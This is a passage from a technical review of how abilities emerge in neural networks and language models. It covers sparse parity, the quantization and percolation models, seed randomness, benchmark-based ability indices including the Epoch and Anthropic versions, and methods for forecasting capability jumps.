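Many of these models use a problem called sparse parity. A network receives a string of random bits and has to work out whether the number of ones in a few hidden positions is odd or even. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 7, the string 0110101 has a one in all three, so the answer is "odd". *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares this to watching a light bulb to find out which few of its many switches work.

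In sparse parity, a network that has found two of three hidden positions can still only guess, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. Its loss also stays at chance level, so a continuous metric would be as flat as accuracy. The choice of metric therefore can't explain a jump in performance on this problem.

There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 positions out of 100. Each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so about 18 examples contain enough information to identify the right one. The hard part is the search. Edelman and colleagues explain that researchers believe no noise-tolerant method is much faster than trying every combination.

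*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) found that many kinds of network learn sparse parity abruptly. The number of training steps before the jump grows roughly as the number of input bits raised to a power proportional to the number of hidden positions. Before the jump, training gradually strengthens the network's response to the hidden positions rather than searching for them at random, but neither the loss nor the error rate shows this progress.

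### Skills ranked by frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues combined 500 parity problems in one dataset. Each problem has its own three hidden positions among 100 bits, and extra control bits indicate which problem the network must solve. Each problem stands for a separate skill, which a network either has or lacks, and some problems are much more common than others.

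If the skills are ranked from most to least common, the share of examples that use skill k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes them add up to 1. With α = 1, this constant is 1.645, so p_k = 0.608/k². Michaud and colleagues assume that networks learn skills in order of frequency, which gives a threshold for each kind of resource.

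- **Parameters.** If every skill takes up c parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/c skills. It learns skill k when N ≥ ck.
- **Data.** A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of skill k. If a network needs τ of them, it learns the skill when D ≥ τ/p_k.
- **Training steps.** If the corrections that teach a skill are proportional to its frequency, the time to learn it is proportional to 1/p_k. Skill k therefore takes k^(α+1) times as many steps as the first skill.

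The next table is an example with α = 1, in which each skill requires 50 parameters and 1,000 examples. The last column assumes that every unlearned skill adds to the loss in proportion to its frequency.

| Skill | Share of examples | Parameters needed | Examples needed | Reducible loss left once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 50 | 1,600 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 500 | 164,000 | 5.8% |
| 31 | 0.06% | 1,550 | 1.6 million | 1.9% |
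| 100 | 0.006% | 5,000 | 16 million | 0.6% |

A network of any size learns only about 31 skills from 1.6 million examples. With that much data, even the largest network would stay at chance on skill 100, but a 5,000-parameter network would learn it from about 16 million examples.

Learning a single skill barely changes the total loss. After the network has learned n skills, the reducible loss is the combined frequency of the remaining skills, which is about 0.608/n here and proportional to n^(−α) in general. Learning skill 100 takes the network from chance to perfect on that skill but lowers the reducible loss by only about 1 percent. The sum of many such small steps looks like a smooth power law, with an exponent of α for parameters and α/(α+1) for data.

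Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks with 10 to 500 hidden units and datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. As predicted, the total loss fell roughly as a power law, while performance on each parity problem changed abruptly. But learning time grew as p_k^(−0.81) instead of the predicted p_k^(−1), so a skill a hundred times rarer took about 42 times as long to learn, not 100. The loss also fell faster with training steps than the theory predicts.

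### Whether text contains discrete skills

Michaud and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the Pythia language models, measuring the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for models of different sizes. The loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many. If most tokens are polygenic, most abilities should improve gradually even if each underlying skill is either fully learned or not learned at all.

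The theory is hard to refute because a gradual curve could come from many hidden jumps or from a process with no jumps. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are discrete, and concede that treating scaling as smooth throughout might be simpler. Some of the sharp drops might also be noise, since they trained only one model of each size.

They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would produce similar corrections to its parameters. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, whereas the loss curve implied 1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the two are compatible. But when they applied the method to the parity data, where they knew the exponent was 1.4, it gave 1.1. The method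 is therefore too inaccurate to confirm the theory.

In principle, researchers could use the theory to forecast the scale at which an ability appears by estimating how often that ability helps predict the training text. Nobody knows how to make that estimate for an ability like writing a legal argument.

### An exactly solvable version

The theory of Michaud and colleagues assumes that skills appear suddenly but doesn't derive this from how networks learn. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, do so with a simplified network. For each skill, the network has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and its strength at the skill is their product. This imitates a network with two layers. Training changes a at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a, so progress is very slow while both are small and then speeds itself up.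 If r is the strength as a share of its final value, it grows at the rate

dr/dt = c · p_k · r(1 − r)

where c is a constant that includes the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

r(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) · e^(−c·p_k·t))

A skill that starts at 1 percent of full strength takes 2.4 units of time to reach 10 percent and another 4.4 to reach 90 percent, where one unit is 1/(c·p_k). A skill that starts at 0.01 percent takes 7.0 units to reach 10 percent and the same 4.4 to go from there to 90 percent. The time to reach 10 percent grows only logarithmically as the starting strength falls. In the earlier reinforcement learning calculation, the delay grew in proportion to 1/p, so rare successes delayed learning far more.

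A real network also has to discover the skills, which are built into the simplified one. Nam and colleagues correct for this with one fitted number per axis. They trained a network on a single parity problem and found that it learned at 1/22 of the speed given by the formula and needed about 800 examples and 4 hidden units. They then used these numbers to predict results for networks learning five problems, with α = 0.6. The table shows what the fitted values imply.

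| Skill | Share of examples | Learning time, compared with the first | Examples needed | Hidden units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,100 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,800 | 12 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 5% | 13.1 | 17,700 | 20 |

The predictions matched where all five skills emerged on each of the three axes. This is a forecast of jumps, although the researchers knew every skill's frequency in advance, which nobody does for text. The shapes of the curves matched less closely. The networks took longer to perfect a skill, and improved more abruptly with more data, than the formula predicts. On the parameter axis, results varied a lot between runs because some networks used hidden units for a rare skill before a common one. A small transformer trained on the same five problems also learned them at times proportional to k^(α+1).

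Nam and colleagues also derive the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between network size and training time, which is to train just long enough to learn the last skill that fits in the network. A network with room for k skills then needs training steps proportional to k^(α+1), so its compute is proportional to k^(α+2). Two skills that are close together in network size can therefore be far apart in training steps or compute.

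| Axis | Threshold for skill k grows as | Skill 100 compared with skill 10, if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | k | 10 times |
| Examples or training steps | k^(α+1) | 100 times |
| Compute, with the best split | k^(α+2) | 1,000 times |

### Skills that combine

In the models described so far, each skill is independent of the others. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied an ability that needs several skills at once. They trained an image generator on simple shapes that could be circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. The training data contained only four of the eight combinations, and they tested whether the generator could draw the other four.

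The generator first learned the combinations in its training data. Around the 20th pass over the data, it began to draw new combinations that differed from one of these in a single property. The last combination, a small blue triangle, differed in two properties, and the generator suddenly began to draw it around the 40th pass. Okawa and colleagues call the number of differing properties the concept distance, and found that it largely determined the order in which abilities appeared.

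Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. Averaging these probabilities instead gives a much smoother curve. This resembles the dispute over exact-match scoring, but they think the average is the misleading measure, because a small red triangle should not get partial credit when the target is a small blue one. The generator learned to change colours late, which delayed the whole ability. The result is therefore better evidence that one missing skill can block a combination than that several gradual improvements multiply into a jump.

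For the general case, they suppose that a network has a chance p of acquiring each component skill at every step and never forgets one. The chance that it has all s components after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^s

The number of components and the speed of learning each one together set the threshold. With p = 1 percent, the formula gives:

| Components | Steps until P = 10% | Steps until P = 50% | Steps until P = 90% |
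|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 69 | 230 |
| 4 | 83 | 183 | 364 |
| 16 | 200 | 315 | 501 |

Each fourfold increase in the number of components raises the threshold by only about 120 steps. Okawa and colleagues describe the curves for more components as sharper, which is true on a logarithmic axis but not on a linear one. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes 219 steps with one component and 301 with sixteen, so the climb is longer on a linear axis. It is much steeper on a logarithmic axis because the step count grows 21-fold during the climb with one component and only 2.5-fold with sixteen.

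### Facts that connect

A network may also need training on enough separate facts before it can infer the rule behind them. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) invented a language with a simple grammar and rules about which properties an entity can have (people can walk, but telephones can't). They trained a transformer on new sentences at every step, so sentences rarely repeated.

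Suppose the training text mentions walking men, stoic men and walking lawyers, but never a stoic lawyer. If each pair in the text is a link between two words, a chain leads from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "stoic", which suggests that lawyers and men are the same kind of thing. No chain leads from "telephone" to "walk". The network can generalise to any pair that a chain connects.

Percolation theory, a branch of mathematics, describes how such chains form. With few links, the points form many small clusters. Once the number of links passes a critical value, one cluster starts to take over much of the graph. For randomly placed links, the critical value is about

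√(number of entities × number of properties)

In the main experiment, each of ten classes had 90 entities and 1,800 properties. The formula implies that a network would need only about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs in a class. Beyond that point, the largest cluster grows in proportion to the number of extra links, so on this account the ability would start with a bend in the curve rather than a vertical jump.

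The formula implies that quadrupling the number of properties should double the training needed to reach the transition. This held when Lubana and colleagues tested which properties the transformer assigned to each entity. The transformer scored 30 to 35 percent on this test, and the pairs it had seen could account for at most 20 percent, so it was doing more than memorising.

The theory worked less well for unscrambling sentences, a task that relies on the same knowledge. On this task, the transition point grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for either exponent. The theory can therefore predict when a network learns a structure, but not yet when it can use that structure in a harder task.

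Their definition of emergence requires sudden improvement on several tasks at once and evidence that the network has just learned a structure those tasks share. This is closer to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for than a jump in one score. In this experiment, the transformer learned the grammar first, within about 100 steps, and its scores on the other tasks rose shortly after it learned the structures those tasks required.

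### Trading one resource for another

In the quantisation model, parameters and data are separate bottlenecks, and more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Edelman and colleagues show that even a single parity problem allows such trades. They prove that training fails for at least one choice of hidden positions if the network has too few resources in total. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance of success is at most about

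2 × parameters × steps × examples / number of possible sets of positions

There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of 10 hidden positions among 100. A network with 10,000 parameters that trains for 1,000 steps on 100,000 examples has at most about a 12 percent chance of learning the hardest of these sets. Doubling the number of parameters, steps or examples doubles this limit. The threshold on each axis therefore depends on the other two and on the failure rate the researcher accepts.

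Edelman and colleagues ran 50 experiments for each combination of network width and dataset size, and found that wider networks often succeeded with fewer examples. They explain this as a parallel search. Each hidden unit starts with random connections, and a few happen to start in a good position to find the hidden bits. A wider network has more of these units.

Some of the networks also showed *grokking*, or delayed generalisation, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. A network that trains repeatedly on a small, fixed set of examples can fit all of them while doing no better than chance on new ones. Long afterwards, its performance on new examples suddenly improves. The network's size and data stay the same throughout, so only the number of training steps differs before and after the improvement. The loss on the training examples is already low by then, so it is little help in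 predicting the improvement.

Lubana and colleagues doubt that grokking is a good model of emergence in language models, though it is sometimes offered as one. Explanations of grokking usually involve a stage in which the network has memorised its training data, and a model that sees each text only once has no such stage. Grokking may become a more relevant comparison as developers repeat training text more often.

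### The order in which skills appear

If frequency or composition determines when networks learn a skill, different models should learn skills in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and published checkpoints from training. They used 53 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together. They counted a task as learned when a model's accuracy on it first passed a fixed level, such as 80 percent.

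Different models learned skills in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. Over 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Even Amber and Crystal, which were trained on very different mixtures of text and code, had a correlation of 0.87. This supports the suggestion in the section on pretraining loss that unrelated abilities can share a loss threshold because models learn things in roughly the same order.

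In 54 of 76 cases, the model passed the composite task after both of its parts, as expected. It passed the composite task before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. Okawa and colleagues' strict rule that a network must have every component first is therefore only a tendency in real models, at least when researchers define the components.

The consistency also depends on how acquiring a task is defined. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a share of each model's own best score instead of a fixed level, the correlations fell substantially. They reasonably argue that a weak model can reach most of its best score without being any good at the task. But tasks that a model never learned all tied for last in its ranking, so tasks too hard for every model could have raised the correlations.

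Liu and colleagues also reconstructed the learning curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks that the model represents similarly. The reconstructions accounted for 68 to 84 percent of the variation on average. The method needs the other curves from the same training run, so it fills in a missing curve rather than forecasting a future one.

### Random seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that two runs of the same size on the same data often produce different skills when their seeds differ, whereas in the deterministic picture they should produce the same ones.

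Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, with few runs in between. The probability that a run landed in the successful group rose gradually with network size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size.

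Suppose five model sizes have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent chance of learning a skill, and a company trains one model of each size. An ordinary emergence plot of these five models has a 57 percent chance of showing a single clean jump, at a size that depends on luck. There is a 41 percent chance that some larger model will lack the skill when a smaller one has it. Averaged over many runs, the share of models with the skill would rise in a straight line.

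There was still a real threshold. No network with one or two layers succeeded, and the successful group appeared abruptly at three layers, which Zhao and colleagues regard as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. This counts against the view that better metrics always remove jumps. It also counts against a fixed size at which an ability appears, since networks of the same size can fall into different groups.

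Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two Qwen2.5 language models. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values and trained each model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this with 80 seeds.

| Model | Share of MMLU questions in training | Result over 80 seeds |
|---|---|---|
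| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most score near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters | over 20% | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around or above 25% |

Random guessing on MMLU gives 25 percent, so the models that scored near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. The experiment therefore mostly shows that luck affects whether a model relearns the format, rather than whether it acquires knowledge. The models' losses on MMLU also split into groups, while their ordinary training losses formed a single smooth cluster. Chance alone can therefore give models with similar training losses different abilities.

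Larger models can be less uniform than smaller ones. In another experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Networks with three layers scored around 70 percent because they applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100 percent, but some learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

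*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* extends this to complete pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one test, models had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some of the small models never learned to do it, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The point in training at which models learned the task also varied between seeds, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next.

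The study also found that, at the jump, several attention heads inside the models switched from attending about equally to all earlier tokens to attending to the few that mattered. Copying these new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump gave that version most of the ability. This is strong evidence that learning which tokens to attend to was the bottleneck for these tasks. However, most of the analysis used a single prompt per task, so it provides little evidence about broad abilities such as answering exam questions.

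*PolyPythias (2025)*, which introduced 45 of these runs, concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. The two findings are compatible, because an average over many skills can be stable while the timing of each one varies. The consistent order that Liu and colleagues found is also compatible with random timing. Their saved copies were about 20 billion tokens apart, and their tasks ranged from copying to multistep reasoning, so moderate shifts in the timing of single skills would leave most of the order unchanged.

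### Which results carry over to large models

The theories rest mainly on small networks and artificial data, and only some of their predictions have support from language models.

| Result | Largest language model tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss hides sudden gains (Michaud and colleagues) | 6.4 billion parameters | True of some tokens, but most improve gradually |
| Skills appear in a similar order (Liu and colleagues) | 13 billion | Held for simple tasks and fixed accuracy levels |
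| Runs of one size split into two groups (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.5 billion, partly retrained | Held for the multiple-choice format |
| Size changes the chance and timing of a skill (ten-seed Pythia study) | 410 million | Held for a few narrow tasks |
| Formulas for the thresholds (Nam, Okawa, Lubana and their colleagues) | None | Tested only on small networks |

The formulas are the hardest part to apply to models trained on large text corpora, because they require the frequency of a skill, the number of its components or the number of links between facts, and nobody can count these in such a corpus. The task diversity threshold of Raventós and colleagues has the same limitation.

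Every skill in the Pythia study became more reliable with size, so luck may matter less for large models, at least for skills that small models sometimes learn. A leading model's newest abilities could still depend on the seed, as digit copying did at 14 million parameters, and a second run with another seed might lack some of them. Companies rarely train a leading model twice, so there is little evidence either way. If the newest abilities do depend on the seed, a forecaster could at most give the probability that a single planned run will acquire them.

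## Ability scores from benchmarks and the forecasting of jumps

Since nobody can count the skills in a text corpus, forecasters usually start from what existing models can do. An ability score combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Like loss, it is a result of training, but researchers measure it on the finished model, so it also reflects reinforcement learning and thinking time.

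### Models and tests on one scale

Models that took different tests are hard to compare, because 60 percent on a hard test may be better than 90 percent on an easy one. Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for human exams, solves this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the idea to AI models and treats each benchmark as one large question:

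score = σ(α · (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α is large when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. A program fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, the pronoun test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

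GPT-4's ability on this scale is 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83 percent. The last column below applies the formula to an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 5.

| Model | Ability | WinoGrande | Imaginary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 80% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 24% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 91% | 80% |
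| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 96% |

The same growth in ability looks gradual on one test and abrupt on the other. Raising a score from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.4/α units of ability, and the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the rise takes 8 years on a test like WinoGrande and 1.6 years on the imaginary test.

The formula is much less helpful before scores begin to rise, because one low score fits different combinations of slope and difficulty. Suppose GPT-5 scores 1 percent on a new test. If the slope is 5, the test's difficulty is about 3.6 and the best models should reach 50 percent in under two years. If the slope is 2, the difficulty is about 4.9 and reaching 50 percent should take over four years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models do well on them yet.

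Even with two low scores to extrapolate from, a forecast can be far off. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at 8 percent and GPT-5 mini, on a medium setting, at 19 percent. Their ability scores are 138.8 and 142.0 on the rescaled index described below. A curve through these two points predicts about 75 percent for GPT-5, which has an ability score of 150, but GPT-5 solved only about a quarter of the problems. The test scores and the ability scores are both noisy, and a steep extrapolation amplifies the noise.

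The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model. This works fairly well on average, but with consistent exceptions. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A specialised skill could therefore jump without much change in the score.

### The Epoch index and the break of 2024

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of these scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the original scale is about 24 points. The index can distinguish models that used similar amounts of training compute. For example, it gives Gopher 104 points and Chinchilla 111, although the intervals for these older models, 82 to 110 and 90 to 116, overlap heavily.

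According to Epoch AI, the score of the best available model rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, though estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar break in an earlier version of the data, with the slope rising 1.95-fold, just short of the doubling its detection method requires to count a change as an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely reported one 38 percent of the time on average.

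Other evidence makes a false alarm less likely here. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking its forecasts for the following six months. It used four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML (a test of machine-learning problems). On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

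WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. This pattern fits the view that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, although models also began thinking for longer at about the same time. It also suggests that the acceleration may be smaller for abilities that are hard to grade.

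The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, which does not fit this explanation well. The method may have caused the gap. If ability jumps and then rises faster, fitting two lines that have to meet will place the break before the jump, so that the second line can climb to the higher level.

The data also do not establish that an increase from 130 to 140 is the same size as one from 140 to 150, because both depend on the S-shaped curve in the formula. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and could turn a steady trend into a gradual acceleration. It could not produce a sharp corner, but a corner and a gentle bend are hard to tell apart with so few leading models. In Epoch AI's comparison, several smoothly accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the two separate lines.

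A forecaster using the index would have missed the change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the trend as it stood in early September 2024, a date picked deliberately as the worst time to forecast from, and the next year's models scored slightly above the projected line.

### Anthropic's version and the break of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic began publishing its own version of the index in its system cards, the reports on testing and safety that accompany its models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that this version follows Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. It first appeared in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the earlier trend. Anthropic fitted two lines to the scores, placing the break between them at different models.

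| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The higher ratio depends almost entirely on the gap between two models released two months apart. Mythos Preview's score is also less certain than most. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the system card, notes that most benchmarks were too easy for it. On the imaginary test above, a model with an ability of 3.0 would score 99.3 percent and one with 3.5 would score 99.9 percent, so almost a year of progress would barely change the score. Few models and tests link the internal results to the public ones, which adds to the uncertainty.

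One possible cause is that Anthropic trained a larger model. Claude Opus 4.7, from a smaller family, came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was only 1.0 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. But scores then rose faster than before, whereas size alone should have produced one jump followed by growth at the old rate. Between June and November 2026, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose from 169.9 to 179.4, or about 23 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph of the scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well.

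nostalgebraist, on the LessWrong page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes that the later break is the 2024 break arriving late. When the index is split by company, OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company had one acceleration, and the overall frontier seemed to have two because the lead changed hands. On this account, Anthropic took longer to apply reinforcement learning on a large scale. That is plausible, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, so the explanation needs a delay of many months between Anthropic's first reasoning model and the full effect. Pretraining probably contributed too, because Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview.

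Others think AI itself was speeding up the research, though Anthropic credited human researchers for the jump at Mythos Preview. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was more convinced after METR examined Anthropic's research in October. He thought extra work done by AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress, and that part of the speedup came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning.

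Outsiders can't settle this yet. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Comparisons between companies need similar care. On Anthropic's version, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, three points below Claude Fable 5.2. 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at public settings.

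### Observational scaling laws

An ability score is useful for studying emergence when it replaces compute on the horizontal axis. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this for 77 open base models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Most families contain three to five models, too few to show the shape of a rise in performance. Combining the families gives many more points, but the families differ in how well they use compute.

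Ruan and colleagues began with the models' results on eight standard benchmarks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models, then the combination that varies next most, and so on. The first component roughly measured general ability and accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. The second emphasised reasoning and the third programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97 percent.

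Two equations then link compute to performance on a new task:

S = θ · log C + ν

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · S + γ

S is the list of three component scores, and p is the model's accuracy on the new task. The constants θ and ν differ between families, while β and γ are the same for all families. Families can therefore differ in how efficiently they use compute, but any two models with the same S should do equally well on the task. Within each of the 12 families shown, the first component followed a straight line against log compute, with R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit).

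The slopes of those lines varied a lot. Ten times the compute raised the first component by 0.52 for Llama 2 models but by only 0.17 for Pythia models. To express ability in familiar units, Ruan and colleagues convert each model's score into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it, which is a form of effective compute. Training Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Based on the published lines for the first component alone, a Llama 2 model would need about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to match it, roughly what Meta used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These two models also score close together on Epoch AI's index, which uses different data, at 111 and 114.

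### Forecasts of supposedly emergent tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. For word unscrambling and questions in Persian, they fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and forecast the performance of the other 30. For arithmetic, they cut the limit to a quarter of that value because many models below the original limit were already nearly perfect. They also removed GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from the benchmarks used to calculate ability.

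The errors below are the square roots of the published mean squared errors, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the fitted curves, compares the Llama 2 compute at which accuracy reaches 50 percent with the limit on the models used for fitting.

| Task | Error with FLOP as the axis | Error with ability as the axis | Midpoint beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 | 14 times |
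| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 | 51 times |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 | 2 times |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 | 5 times |

Ability was the better predictor on every task. The improvement was largest for multiplication, but the forecasts for multiplication and subtraction required little extrapolation. In many cases, the models used for fitting also scored slightly above chance, so they had begun to show the rise. Fitting only to models that scored exactly at chance would have been a harder test.

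Three of the four curves were steeper on the ability axis than on the raw compute axis, and all four were easier to predict. For subtraction, the fitted curve climbs from 10 to 90 percent over about a 60-fold range of raw compute, but only a 6-fold range of Llama 2 compute. The rise looked more gradual on the raw compute axis because efficient and inefficient model families were mixed together. An ability can therefore appear quickly and still be forecast from weaker models.

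Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 to guard against choosing a formula to suit their data. That September, they tested the formulas on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times as much compute as the default limit. They report that the forecasts stayed accurate.

The same approach predicted the benefit of a chain of thought, which some researchers had described as emergent too. The fitted curves for GSM8K give these accuracies:

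| Llama 2 compute, in FLOP | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2% | 3% |
| 10²³ | 7% | 19% |
| 10²⁴ | 18% | 64% |

Reasoning step by step hardly helps the weakest model and more than triples the score of the strongest, although both curves are smooth.

The method also works for some models whose compute is secret. On AgentBench, a collection of tasks that require many actions in a row, the forecasts for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were off by about 1.5 points. This test covers only two models, but both scored much higher than any model used in the fit.

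### Can ability predict ability?

One objection is that these forecasts are circular, because they use test scores to predict test scores. It may be unsurprising that a model that does well on eight benchmarks also does well on a ninth. The standard definition of emergence is also about scale, and a developer can't choose a model's ability score before training.

Ruan and colleagues reply through the design of their tests. They forecast performance on tasks that were not among the benchmarks that defined ability, for models stronger than those used in the fit. If subtraction had appeared at a level of general ability unrelated to where weaker models began to improve, the forecasts would have failed. Ability scores fail on some tasks, such as the image questions in GeoBench, so the way they are constructed doesn't guarantee their success elsewhere.

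So the result is not empty, but the objection still limits its use in forecasting. To place Llama 3.1 405B on the ability axis, someone first had to train it and run the standard benchmarks. By then, running the target task as well would usually be easy. The method is more useful when the target is expensive to test, such as a long task with many steps, or when a researcher wants to know whether a technique will keep helping stronger models.

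A forecast made before training must also use the first equation, which means extending a model family's line from compute to ability. That line holds only while the training recipe stays the same. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws don't carry over directly to pretraining decisions, and that they did not account for benchmark questions leaking into training data. A leak that affects the eight benchmarks but not the target task would make a model look more able than it is.

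### Moving the threshold with fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues asked whether researchers could predict an ability when every available model scores at chance. Their method relies on the fact that models fine-tuned on examples of a task begin to do it at a higher pretraining loss than models that are only prompted. Fine-tuning on more examples raises this threshold further, until small models can reach it.

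Researchers fine-tune models of several strengths on different amounts of data and record the loss at which each curve rises above chance. They then extrapolate to the case with almost no examples. The numbers here are invented.

| Fine-tuning examples | Loss at which scores start to rise |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.2 |
| About 10, treated as equal to a prompt | 2.1 (forecast) |

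If the best available model has a loss of 2.15, it would fail the prompted task, but a slightly better one is forecast to succeed.

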